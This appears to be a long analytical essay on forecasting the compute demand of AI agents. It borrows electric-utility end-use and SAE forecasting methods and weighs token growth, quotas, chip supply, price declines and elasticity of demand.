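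Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, provides an example of the gap between the price of heavy agent use and the price of a subscription. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts his spending on 100 agents at about $13,000 per agent per month, far more than any subscription covers. An optimised version would still have cost about $3,000 per agent. When someone runs agents like these on a flat monthly plan, the provider pays the difference.

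The five reasons affect compute forecasts differently. Search summaries and subsidised requests occupy chips just as paid requests do, so they belong in a count of present use, but that use could fall if Google generated fewer summaries or a price war ended. Customers changing routes distort OpenRouter's figures, but these changes cancel out in a total across all providers. Counting repeated context in full overstates compute, because most of it comes from the cache.

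Each of these effects lowers the growth rate only if its share of the total changes. If search summaries made up half of Google's tokens in both years, everything else also grew 6.7 times. To reduce that growth to 2.5 times, the share of tokens that reflect real demand would have to fall by more than 60% in a year, for example from 80% to 30%. That is possible in a year when agents began rereading so much text, but Matsuoka does not show a calculation, so the estimate of 2 to 3 times is best read as an informed judgement.

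Matsuoka treats even that as an upper limit, arguing that in the second quarter of 2026 companies stopped giving agents as much context as possible and began cutting their token use. Surveys found about 60% of enterprises limiting their AI spending. If so, growth rates from before the change would be a poor guide to future growth, and Matsuoka wanted two quarters of new data before settling on a rate. Total token use can still rise while tokens per task fall, if the number of tasks grows fast enough.

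The data since July don't show the slowdown. Google's API traffic grew at a yearly rate of 3.8 times in the three months to October, though some of that could be business won from competitors. Search summaries can't explain the growth, because the API requests come from other companies' software. OpenRouter's traffic probably grew at a yearly rate of about seven times over the summer, but it is small and could also be gaining customers from elsewhere. For the tokens that providers serve, growth of roughly 4 to 7 times a year fits the latest figures better than 2 to 3 times or 10 times. The range of 2 to 3 times is more relevant to Matsuoka's question of whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of new data centres.

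### Demand that quotas hide

None of the figures so far include unserved demand. When a customer wants more tokens than their quota allows, the provider records only the tokens it served. Suppose eight customers each want 5 million tokens a day, two each want 40 million, and each customer's quota is 10 million. Demand is 120 million tokens a day, but the provider records 60 million. If every customer's demand then doubles, total demand rises to 240 million, but recorded use rises only 67%, to 100 million.

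Agents make this problem worse because a few heavy users account for most of the spending, and they reach a quota first. Quotas at busy hours also flatten the recorded peak, so a planner who took the highest recorded hour as peak demand would order too few chips. Some blocked users come back at night or switch to another provider, so the demand one company turns away is larger than the demand the whole industry fails to serve.

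Unserved demand comes only from a shortage or a limit set by the seller, not from a limit set by an employer. Some Apple engineers are allowed to use up to $300 of tokens a day, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. An engineer may want more, but Apple is the customer, and it has decided that more tokens are not worth buying at the current price.

OpenAI does not cap use by its own staff, and its median researcher uses twice Apple's limit. That gap is not a direct estimate of unserved demand, because OpenAI's researchers get free tokens and early access to new models, and they work on AI itself. Their use shows how much heavy users might want when tokens are free. Flat-rate subscriptions have a similar effect on customers outside the company, because an extra request costs them nothing until the quota runs out. Usage records therefore include some use that subscribers would not buy at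 API prices and leave out some that they would.

Providers could estimate unserved demand more precisely by counting in their own logs how many requests they refuse, how many customers reach a limit and how many of those customers return later. Without these counts, a forecaster can only add an allowance for unserved demand and report it separately from measured use.

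## End-use models, from electricity to agents

A planner who has only token totals can extrapolate the trend but can't work out what would change it. Electric utilities have the same problem because their sales records show how much electricity customers bought but not what they used it for. Many utilities therefore use an end-use model, which forecasts total demand by adding up the demand from each kind of equipment.

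The simplest end-use model multiplies the number of homes by the share that own an appliance (its saturation) and by the electricity that one appliance uses in a year. If 60% of 100,000 homes have central air conditioning and each system uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, cooling takes 180 million kWh. The forecaster repeats this for other uses, such as heating, lighting and refrigerators, and then considers how each input will change. Saturation can't pass 100%, so growth from rising saturation must eventually stop. Engineers can also estimate how much a stricter efficiency standard will save.

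*Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting* (Giraldez, Mandelman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from a task force of grid planners, describes simpler models that extend past growth. These need little data, but they ignore the economy, policy and the weather. Other simpler models use regression to relate sales to weather and income, and they work well as long as customers keep using electricity in the same ways.

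By contrast, the total from a pure engineering model rarely matches metered consumption. *Improved Calibration for End-Use Models* (Kavalec, 2025) shows that the total from the California Energy Commission's residential model for the territory of PG&E, a large utility, was 3.5% below recorded consumption in 2006 and 2.7% above it in 2019.

### The statistically adjusted end-use method

The statistically adjusted end-use (SAE) method combines the two approaches by using engineering estimates to structure the forecast and a regression on actual sales to correct those estimates. Itron, which sells forecasting software and advice to utilities, describes the version for homes in *Short- and Long-Term Monthly Sales Forecasting Using Statistically Adjusted End-Use Models*.

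The method splits a household's monthly use into heating, cooling and everything else. Meters record only the sum, so the forecaster builds an estimate of each part. For heating, the estimate is

XHeat = HeatIndex × HeatUse

HeatIndex describes the equipment that people own. For each type of heater, the forecaster takes the kWh it used per household in a base year and multiplies by

(share now ÷ efficiency now) ÷ (share in base year ÷ efficiency in base year)

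Adding the results for all types gives the index. More heaters push it up and more efficient heaters push it down.

HeatUse describes how hard people run the equipment:

HeatUse = (degree days ÷ normal degree days) × (household size)^0.25 × (income)^0.20 × (price)^−0.30

Degree days measure how cold the weather was and for how long. Household size, income and price are each divided by their base-year values. The exponents are elasticities, so a 10% rise in price multiplies heating use by 1.10^−0.30, or about 0.97. *Commercial Statistically Adjusted End-Use Model* gives a version for businesses that replaces household size and income with economic output and uses a weaker price exponent of −0.18.

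Here is a small example, with Itron's base-year figures and invented changes since then.

| Equipment | Base-year kWh per household | Share, relative to base | Efficiency, relative to base | New kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric furnaces | 421 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 379 |
| Electric room heaters | 71 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 71 |
| Heat pumps | 516 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 704 |
| Furnace fans | 532 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 532 |
| HeatIndex | 1,540 | | | 1,686 |

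Suppose the year is 5% colder than normal, electricity costs 10% more than in the base year and incomes are 5% higher. HeatUse is then 1.05 × 0.97 × 1.01, or about 1.03, and XHeat is about 1,737 kWh.

The last step is the regression on recorded sales:

Use = b₁ × XHeat + b₂ × XCool + b₃ × XOther + error

If the engineering estimates were perfect, each slope would be 1. A heating slope of 1.1 would mean actual heating use runs 10% above the estimate, and the forecaster would raise 1,737 kWh to about 1,910. In Itron's example, the first slopes were 1.33 for heating, 1.23 for cooling and 0.86 for everything else, with an average error of 4.5%. Adding monthly effects, humidity and time trends cut the error to 1.7%.

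Those trends, added to fit the past, can end up driving the forecast. In the final version, the cooling slope rises by 0.28 every decade. Itron points out that this growth continues into the forecast, where it more than offsets the expected gains in air conditioner efficiency.

The elasticities come from an existing database because a few years of monthly sales are rarely enough to estimate the effects of price, income and household size separately. With the elasticities fixed, the regression estimates only a few slopes.

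The method's larger benefit, compared with accuracy, is that a forecaster can find the source of an error. When a 2001 forecast went wrong after 2006, Itron compared it with later data for each end use and traced most of the error outside heating and cooling to more efficient lighting. The next forecast could then use better lighting figures. Accuracy was not the main reason utilities adopted the method. Itron's *Are SAE Models Accurate?* (2015) reports a survey in which users of the method missed the next year's sales by 1.46% on average and users of other methods by 1.53%. That difference is negligible, and one year is a short test for a ten-year forecast. Almost 60 North American companies were using the method by 2015, and ISO New England, which runs that region's grid, still uses inputs from it in its 2026 forecast.

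### The same calculation for agents

For agents, the equipment is a model running on rented chips, and the appliance owner is someone who uses agents for a given kind of work. The chips needed for that work are

people who could use agents × share who do × tasks per person per day × chip-seconds per task ÷ (86,400 × chip utilisation)

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. The forecaster adds up the results for all kinds of work.

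Suppose one million people handle insurance claims, 30% of them use agents, each gives an agent ten claims a day, and a claim takes 20 chip-seconds. That makes 60 million chip-seconds a day, enough to keep about 700 chips busy around the clock. If the chips are busy only half the time, the provider needs about 1,400. If the share of users rises to 45% the next year and better software cuts the chip time per claim by a third, the provider still needs about 1,400. In HeatIndex, efficiency gains can likewise offset growth in the number of heat pumps.

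The number of tasks per person plays the part of HeatUse and also responds to price. Chip-seconds per task come from the token counts by type described earlier. The regression should come before the conversion to chips, because providers publish tokens and not chip-seconds:

observed tokens = b₁ × coding estimate + b₂ × customer service estimate + … + error

Data from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, provide measured values for two of these inputs. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of its US agent sessions from the first week of June 2026. They define a turn as one request from a person plus everything the agent does in response, which is roughly what a forecaster would call a task. The 3.2 million users in the sample made 95 million turns, or about 30 each, and the agents read about 470,000 input tokens per turn. This comes to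 about 14 million input tokens per user per week, or 2 million a day. The figure could be higher if the sample missed some of a user's sessions.

Coding is also too broad to be a single end use. Liu and colleagues sorted users into five types, whose average tokens per turn ranged from 23,000 to 1.1 million. Total tokens could therefore grow without more users or turns if people moved from lighter to heavier types of work.

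### The case of software engineers

Epoch AI's estimate for software engineers, mentioned at the start, is an end-use calculation for one occupation. It multiplies the number of engineers who use AI daily by either 1 million output tokens a day, Meta's rate, or 25 million, the most that Apple's spending limit would buy:

30 million × 0.47 × 1 million ÷ 86,400 ≈ 160 million tokens per second

30 million × 0.47 × 25 million ÷ 86,400 ≈ 4 billion tokens per second

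The range comes almost entirely from tokens per person.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 20 million | 50 million | 2.5 |
| Share who use AI daily | 37% | 47% | 1.3 |
| Output tokens per person per day | 1 million | 25 million | 25 |

The number of engineers depends on who counts as one. Epoch AI cites estimates from 20 to 50 million, and SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) gives 48.4 million developers.

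The 47% comes from a 2025 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow and covers AI tools of any kind. Only 14% of respondents in that survey used agents daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put daily agent use at 37% in April 2026, based on 1,100 responses. Respondents volunteer, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or email list, so they may not represent developers worldwide. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow also reworded its annual question about AI in 2026, which makes the trend hard to read. Even so, replacing 47% with 14% would lower the estimate by a factor of only 3.4.

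Part of the 25-fold gap in tokens per person comes from price. Epoch AI estimates that Apple's limit of $300 a day buys 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 but only 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of model therefore accounts for a factor of five, and the difference between Apple's limit and Meta's use for the other factor of five.

The estimate also depends on the ratio of input to output tokens. At Epoch AI's ratio of 25 to 1, with 80% of the input cached, $300 buys 5 million output tokens at Claude Opus 4.5 prices. At the much higher ratio in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, it buys only 1.3 million, and Meta's figure falls to about 80,000, as noted earlier. These lower figures give about 220 million and 13 million tokens per second, respectively, so the true rate could be below the lower estimate of 160 million.

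Neither company is typical. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, estimates that the median developer in its data uses about $52 of tokens a month and the developer at the 90th percentile about $691. At Apple's limit, an engineer could spend $6,300 in 21 working days. SemiAnalysis reports that among companies using the expense platform Ramp, the median spends $136 a year per employee on AI and the 99th percentile almost $90,000. It estimates that Meta spends $50,000 or more.

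A heavy user's token consumption is a poor estimate of the average. Hollick, in *The asymmetry of token consumption*, reports that the top 10% of people using the coding tool Cursor account for nearly two-thirds of its tokens. The average person in that group uses about 18 times as many tokens as the average person outside it, and 6 to 7 times the overall average. If Meta's staff resemble Cursor's top tenth, applying their rate to every engineer would overstate total use by a factor of 6 to 7. Of the most active Cursor users, 87% had started an agent while another was running, compared with 25% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. If running agents in parallel spreads, tokens per person could rise a long way even after most engineers have adopted agents.

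### Comparing the estimate with observed totals

Multiplying by all tokens, not just output tokens, makes the estimate comparable with the total for all providers, about 5 billion tokens per second in May 2026. The table keeps Epoch AI's 14.1 million daily users and varies only the usage per user.

| Rate applied to every daily user | Tokens per person per day | Tokens per second | Compared with all providers |
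|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot users | 2 million | 330 million | 7% |
| Meta employees | 24 million | 3.9 billion | 78% |
| Apple's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 million | 21 billion | 4 times |
| Apple's limit, Kimi K2.6 | 650 million | 106 billion | 21 times |

The Apple rows can't describe present use, even if the total for all providers is off by a factor of two. They describe what engineers might use if every employer were as generous as Apple, which is closer to what Epoch AI set out to estimate. The Meta row is also very unlikely. Google alone served about 24% of the total, much of it for purposes other than coding, so Google's share and the share in the Meta row add up to more than 100% before counting anyone else. Coding by professional engineers probably used well under half of all tokens in May, and a forecast of future demand should start from that share.

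Grid planners often face this kind of disagreement. A bottom-up forecast adds up customers or appliances, and a top-down forecast starts from the economy or the whole system's sales. In California, local utilities' forecasts added up to far more than the state's forecast in the early years and matched it only later. Giraldez and colleagues say that either the local planners were overestimating demand, which would lead to too much building, or the state was underestimating it, which would lead to shortages. They found no public comparison of the two approaches for newer technologies such as rooftop solar and electric vehicles, so planners have no record showing which to trust.

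Their guide recommends looking for the source of the gap. Planners check whether both forecasts cover the same things, whether either counts a customer twice, and whether the peaks fall at the same time. Some utilities then keep the top-down forecast and raise it only in fast-growing areas where local planners know of new customers. Others replace it with the sum of the local forecasts.

The same checks work for tokens:

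- **Coverage.** One total may include input tokens, free use or models on companies' own servers when the other does not.
- **Double counting.** Some of the models behind Copilot come from other companies, so adding GitHub's tokens to those companies' totals could count the same tokens twice. Utilities have this problem when a new factory appears both in a list of expected customers and, a year later, in the sales records from which they project growth.
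- **Timing of peaks.** Copilot's US traffic in the daytime reached four to five times its starting level on the first night of the week. Suppose agents in two regions each need 100 chips at their own peak, but one region needs only 40 when the other peaks. The provider needs 140 chips and not 200, and planners would call 140 ÷ 200, or 0.7, the coincidence factor.
- **Certainty.** Eversource, a utility in Massachusetts, sorts expected new customers into five levels, from "certain" (the customer has paid and a work order exists) down to "forecasted" (an extrapolation from past data). A signed contract for compute and a chief executive's plan to use agents deserve similarly different weights.

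Utilities also apply a discount, known as a derating factor, to the power that data centres request. In some regions the centres draw less than half of what they request. No comparable record exists of how companies' announced plans to use agents compare with their actual use.

### Missing uses, missing users and scarce data

An end-use forecast leaves out any use that the forecaster hasn't listed, so utilities forecast new uses separately. Itron's *Green Mountain Power FY 2026 Budget Forecast Report* (2025), written for a utility in Vermont, keeps the share of homes with heat pumps constant in its main model and then adds expected heat pumps, electric vehicles and solar panels. The main forecast is flat, so nearly all the change comes from these additions. The California Energy Commission (2026) similarly builds scenarios for data centres from the connection requests that utilities receive.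 It does not know how many projects developers will finish, when they will finish them, or how much power each will use.

A catch-all category helps only a little. In correcting the model for PG&E's territory, Kavalec assigns 43% of the gap between modeled and recorded consumption to "miscellaneous" uses, mainly small plug-in devices. A forecast of agents' compute use would need a similar category for work that surveys don't cover, and that category could easily become the largest.

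The formula also starts from people, and some agents have no human user. Liu and colleagues found that agents themselves started 87% of model calls on Copilot. That is not a problem for the formula, because each of those calls belongs to a turn that a person began. The problem arises when software starts an agent on a schedule, or when an agent starts others that keep working after the person's task is done. If each agent starts r others on average, and each of those does the same, one agent leads to

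1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

agents in total, as long as r is below 1. With r at 0.5 the total is 2, and with r at 0.9 it is 10. If r reaches 1, the total has no limit except budgets and quotas. A small error in r could therefore matter more than any error in the number of users.

Commercial electricity models suggest a way to forecast compute for agents that have no particular user. No one person owns the lights in an office building, so these models multiply floor space by kWh per square foot. A forecaster could likewise multiply the number of events that trigger agents, such as insurance claims or proposed software changes, by the share that agents handle and the tokens used per event. Businesses already count many of these events for other reasons.

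Fitting the slopes is harder than listing the uses. Itron estimated its Vermont models for homes and small businesses from 14 years of monthly data, or 168 observations. Kavalec had 11 groups of end uses but only 21 yearly observations for each planning area. Several of the groups also rose and fell together, and use for heating and use for water heating had a correlation of 0.99. An ordinary regression fitted the past well but produced what Kavalec calls "nonsense" coefficients and sometimes forecast negative consumption. To fix this, he pooled the data from all the planning areas, for 147 observations in total, and used principal components analysis to combine the 11 groups into three uncorrelated series.

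There is much less public data on tokens than on electricity. Google has published only four comparable monthly totals in two years, and a regression with four slopes would fit them perfectly, so we would learn nothing from the fit. Most uses of agents have also grown at the same time, so their effects would be hard to separate even with more data. Pooling data from several providers, as Kavalec did with planning areas, would help if the providers published totals counted in the same way.

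Until then, a single correction factor is safer. The commercial SAE model uses one for its base year, multiplying every engineering estimate by the ratio of actual sales to the sum of the estimates. Suppose a forecaster estimates 2 billion tokens per second for coding, 0.5 billion for customer service and 1.5 billion for everything else, and the observed total is 5 billion. Multiplying each estimate by 1.25 makes the sum match. But if the missing billion belongs to a use that nobody listed, the correction inflates the other three estimates, and the forecast applies their growth rates to that billion instead of the missing use's own rate.

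### A published forecast by use

Some research firms sell forecasts of inference by use. ABI Research's *AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) forecasts that by 2035 code generation will need about 24 gigawatts, more than half of all inference, and text generation will need 7. It forecasts that code will overtake text in 2027. These figures imply a total below 48 gigawatts, with less than 17 for images, video and everything else.

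ABI Research attributes the growth in code to heavy use of agents and wide adoption, but the public summary omits the number of users, tokens per task, chip efficiency and utilisation. The underlying data are for sale. It is unclear whether an agent that handles insurance claims counts as code, text or something else.

As a rough check, 24 gigawatts divided among SlashData's 48.4 million developers is about 500 watts each around the clock, or 12 kWh a day. With 2026 chips drawing full power all the time, that would run about 20 of Hausfather's median coding sessions per developer per day. Hausfather considers himself an unusually heavy user. More efficient chips would raise the number of sessions. The forecast therefore requires some combination of many more people writing software with agents, far more work per person, and agents that run without anyone asking. A buyer would need to know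 how much of the growth comes from each, because growth in users is limited in a way that growth in agents may not be.

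## Chip supply, prices and rationing

An end-use forecast can add up to more tokens than the world's chips can produce. If it does, either an input is wrong or something will hold use down, such as higher prices, quotas or a move to smaller models. Forecasters therefore need to check demand against an estimate of supply.

### What the chips can serve

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated capacity at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on context length. That is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for each person alive.

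These totals depend on Epoch AI's assumption that providers use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. This raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. The choice of model matters more. The estimate uses Kimi K2.6, which is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5, whose output costs 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's, is a significantly larger model, so the same chips would produce fewer tokens from it.

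Epoch AI expected capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. The arithmetic speed of the world's chips was growing at that rate and their memory speed by a factor of 4.1 a year, and in the long run whichever grows more slowly limits capacity.

Chip sales suggest that growth in raw compute is slowing. Stewart reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about 6 times in 2023. By Epoch AI's count, total installed computing power has grown faster, about 3.3 times a year since 2022, because that period includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate. The two rates already seem to be converging, since Li's November 2026 measurement put growth in raw compute at 2.6 times in a year.

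Li's higher figure for agentic inference, 4.6 times, comes from an index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Suppose one step of an agent's work takes an old chip 1 second of arithmetic and 4 seconds of reading memory. The chip does both at once, so the step takes 4 seconds. A new chip with twice the arithmetic speed and four times the memory speed needs half a second for the arithmetic and 1 second for the memory, so the step takes 1 second. The new chip has twice the FLOP/s but does this step four times as fast.

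A chip's memory size also matters, because spreading a model over more chips means more traffic between them, which slows the system down. Matsuoka calculates that GLM-5.2, a large open model from China, needs about 750 gigabytes of fast memory before it stores any context. That takes ten of Nvidia's older H100 chips but only three GB300s.

Such an index can also show less growth than FLOP/s. A GB300 rack has 50% more arithmetic speed and 54% more memory than a GB200 rack, but its memory is no faster, so work limited by memory speed gains little from the upgrade except room for more sessions. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that the ratio of arithmetic to memory that agents need varies widely with the task and the model, so no single index fits all of them. The 4.6-fold rise also covers only one year, which may not be typical because a new generation of chips arrived during it.

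### When demand would overtake supply

Epoch AI's proxies for demand, the software engineers' estimate discussed above, ran from 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second, and it took demand to be growing about tenfold a year. If demand D grows by a factor of g a year and supply S by a factor of h, they meet after

t = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ ln(g ÷ h) years

With supply at 6 billion (the estimate for 25,000 input tokens) and the high figure for demand, t is ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.94), or 0.38 years, a little under five months. With the low figure it is ln(30) ÷ ln(2.94), or 3.2 years. The growth rates matter as much as the starting point:

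| Demand growth a year | Supply growth a year | Starting demand of 4 billion | Starting demand of 0.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.4× | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 10× | 4.6× | 6 months | 4.4 years |
| 7× | 3.4× | 7 months | 4.7 years |
| 7× | 4.6× | 12 months | 8.1 years |
| 4× | 3.4× | 2.5 years | 21 years |
| 4× | 4.6× | Never | Never |

The number of tokens served has recently grown by a factor of 4 to 7 a year, which falls in the lower rows of the table. If Li's rate for capacity and the low end of that range are both right, there is no reason to expect a shortage.

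Capacity also depends on context length. If every request held 128,000 input tokens with nothing in the cache, capacity would be 0.5 billion. The high figure for demand would already be eight times larger, and the low figure would reach capacity in ten months. At 8,000 tokens, the high figure would reach capacity in a year and a half and the low figure in a little over four years.

The calculation also mixes dates, because the supply figure counts chips sold by the end of 2025 and the demand figures are from spring 2026. At growth of 3.4 times a year, the supply figure would have risen from 6 billion to about 10 billion by May 2026, and the crossing would come between ten months and 3.6 years after that.

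Both the demand and supply figures have larger omissions. The demand figures cover only software engineers, and the supply figure excludes the other chips that provide about 60% of the world's AI computing power. Including all of those chips would overstate supply, because Epoch AI finds that the leading developers do not use most AI compute. Smaller language-model companies, image and video generators, recommender systems and biology models use some of the rest, and the leading developers use part of their own share for training.

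Usage data won't show when demand for compute overtakes supply, because use can't exceed capacity. A planner would instead see prices that stop falling, stricter quotas and slower replies.

### From memory chips to agents

Another approach starts from chip production. The scarcest parts of an AI chip are high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor) and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's supply of both, by value, in 2025. Because memory limits how many AI chips companies can make, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027. It converts those into an equivalent number of GB300 chips, then multiplies by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once.

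A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of this memory, so each exabyte (a billion gigabytes) that manufacturers ship is enough for about 3.5 million chips. If each chip ran five agents, a number chosen only for illustration, those chips would run about 17 million agents.

The last step in the calculation is the least certain. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a benchmark that can measure it, AA-AgentPerf, which replays real coding sessions and adds agents until the system misses its speed targets. The result depends heavily on the model. Li's range of 30 to 170 million agents covers several frontier models, with Claude Fable 5 at 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model.

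Li and Bye then compare these agents with human workers. An agent that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so 170 million agents would supply as many hours as about 700 million full-time employees. The United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison counts only hours, although agents can work faster than people and the quality of their work varies. Construction delays could also keep many of the chips from reaching working data centres.

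The revenue check is more useful to a forecaster, because it tests the supply estimate against what customers pay. Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers, at current API prices, which would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Even that may be too high, because Anthropic and OpenAI were earning a combined $105 billion a year in October, which would grow to about $790 billion after fifteen months at that rate.

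If the same chips earned $1 trillion, the companies would be charging 62% to 81% less for their compute than they do now, or selling only 4% to 8% of it instead of 20%. If they kept current prices and still sold 20%, revenue would have to grow much faster than fivefold a year. Li and Bye conclude that companies may be building for faster growth than the present trend, and that there could be a glut of agents.

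### How fast prices fall

Much of the argument about future demand depends on falling prices, and estimates of how fast they fall vary widely. Roodman and Bye's figure of 13-fold a year is an average over the life of a capability. The cost of matching a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies by subject, at 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

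Louis Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline. He matched 21,024 list prices with a capability scale he built from benchmark scores, and estimated that the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 59%.

Zhu's price index is hedonic, meaning that he fits a statistical relation between price and quality and uses it to estimate how the price of a fixed quality has changed. Suppose a model sells for $10 per million tokens, and a year later a rival with twice the capability also sells for $10. Zhu's index records a fall, while an index that follows each model's own price records no change. In his data, the price of a typical model already on sale fell only about 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from better models arriving at prices close to the old ones, and half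 of it came in two months, February and September 2025.

His index did not fall from January to July 2026. He also found no clear decline in the price of a completed task. However, his data on task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier that Roodman and a colleague at Epoch AI tracked, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

Zhu acknowledges that six of the benchmarks that anchor his scale show signs that models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out these benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models but roughly halved the estimated price decline under two of his three statistical treatments.

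Roodman and Bye track the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score, so their rate of 13 times a year applies to a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper model reaches that score. Zhu averages over all models on sale, including those people buy for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. A forecaster might use Roodman and Bye's faster rate for bulk work that any adequate model can do, such as sorting customer emails. Zhu's slower rate is safer for coding agents, whose users tend to want the newest model.

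Neither Roodman and Bye nor Zhu gives a price for agents. Roodman and Bye used tests of mathematics, science and games. Zhu's prices assume three input tokens for every output token and no discount for cached text, whereas the programmers' sessions in *TraceLab* had nearly 300 input tokens per output token, and almost all of the input was cached.

### How use responds to price

As in the heating formula, the response of use to price is an elasticity, here ε:

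tokens = k × price^(−ε)

If a provider halves the compute per token and passes on the whole saving, the price halves and use is multiplied by 2^ε. Total compute is then multiplied by 2^(ε − 1), so it falls by 29% if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and doubles if ε is 2. The extra use is called the rebound. When it outweighs the saving, the result is called the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

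The best estimate so far puts the elasticity close to the middle case. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. It found short-run elasticities just above one, which it describes as preliminary, and concluded that there was limited scope for a Jevons effect. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, partly because people kept paying for expensive models such as Claude Sonnet. It also reports that some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new uses that total tokens rose. Heavy use of expensive models is weak evidence of how demand responds to price, since people may have chosen them for their quality.

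An elasticity near one explains only part of the growth in use. With ε at 1.1 and Zhu's 40% annual fall in price, use would grow by a factor of (1 ÷ 0.6)^1.1, or about 1.75, each year. Tokens served have been growing 4 to 7 times a year, so other causes, such as new users and new kinds of work, must account for the remaining factor of 2.3 to 4. With the 13-fold price fall, the same formula gives growth of 17 times a year, well above what providers now record. Customers evidently do not respond to cheaper access to last year's capability as they would to a price cut of that size. A short-run estimate may also miss slower changes, such as companies redesigning their work around agents once agents are cheap enough.

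Price also seems to have little effect on how many tokens an agent uses per request. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates this elasticity in four ways, and the results range from −0.12 to +0.19, so even the direction of the effect is unclear. Among coding agents, tokens per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. At an elasticity of −0.12, prices would have had to fall several thousandfold to cause that rise. Changes in what agents do explain it far better. The same study found that more capable models attract more complex work, which raises tokens per request whatever the price.

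That rise also bears on Matsuoka's argument that companies began cutting their token use in the second quarter. He cites a collapse in tokens per request among businesses, but the figures for coding agents nearly tripled during and after the supposed cutback. Large companies may have reduced their use while other users of coding agents increased theirs, but the coding data show no general decline.

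### The shift to smaller models

When prices fall, buyers can spend less on the same quality or get better quality for the same money, and in 2025 they mostly chose better quality. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in the 2026 journal version of their paper that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold and that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Even so, the capability score of the median token rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year, according to a passage from the article quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

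Cheap models gained share in 2026. Matsuoka reports that models priced under $1 per million input tokens rose from 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January to 41% in June. Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 60% by mid-2026. Cloud companies now also sell software that routes each request to the cheapest model that can handle it.

The trends are compatible, because a cheap model of 2026 can match an expensive one of 2025, but they push compute forecasts in opposite directions. Output from DeepSeek V4 Flash sells for 9 to 18 cents per million tokens, and output from Anthropic's Opus models for $25 to $30. Price is a rough guide to compute, but the gap is more than a hundredfold, so moving a modest amount of work from Opus to Flash frees a lot of chips. Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage to move ordinary users to smaller models that soon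 match today's best, rather than price them out. It expects the largest models to go to work that justifies their price, such as coding.

### Quotas and off-peak offers

Electric utilities can reduce demand at their busiest hour instead of building another power station, which the industry calls demand response. They can charge more for that hour, pay customers to use less, or interrupt service to customers who accepted interruptions in return for a lower rate. Anthropic's peak-hour quota cuts are a form of demand response, as are the incentives it has offered to work at other times. Batch pricing, which gives customers a discount for accepting a delayed answer, can also reduce demand at peak hours.

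Suppose a provider needs 800 chips for twelve hours during the day and 400 for twelve hours at night, so it must own 800. If it persuades customers to move a quarter of their daytime work to the night, it can do the same work with 600 chips running around the clock, a quarter fewer. Agents suit this better than chatbots because chatbot users expect quick replies, but a long software repair can often wait until night.

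An idle chip costs nearly as much to own as a busy one, so providers have a reason to offer deep discounts when demand is low. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100 chips ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how busy the chips were.

Moving work to the night can delay a shortage only once, by about three months in this example. The crossing dates above compare average demand with the capacity of chips running around the clock, but peak demand here is a third above the average. With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, chips would run short at the busiest hour about three months before average demand exceeded supply. Spreading the load evenly would remove that gap.

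Quotas have drawbacks that off-peak prices avoid. If a quota stops an agent in the middle of a session, the provider may discard the stored context before the customer returns. The 50-call session from earlier ends with 118,000 tokens of context, and processing them again would double the new tokens the chips have to read. Quotas also block urgent requests as well as trivial ones, while off-peak prices let customers decide which requests can wait. Still, quotas are simple to apply to subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee and have no hourly price.

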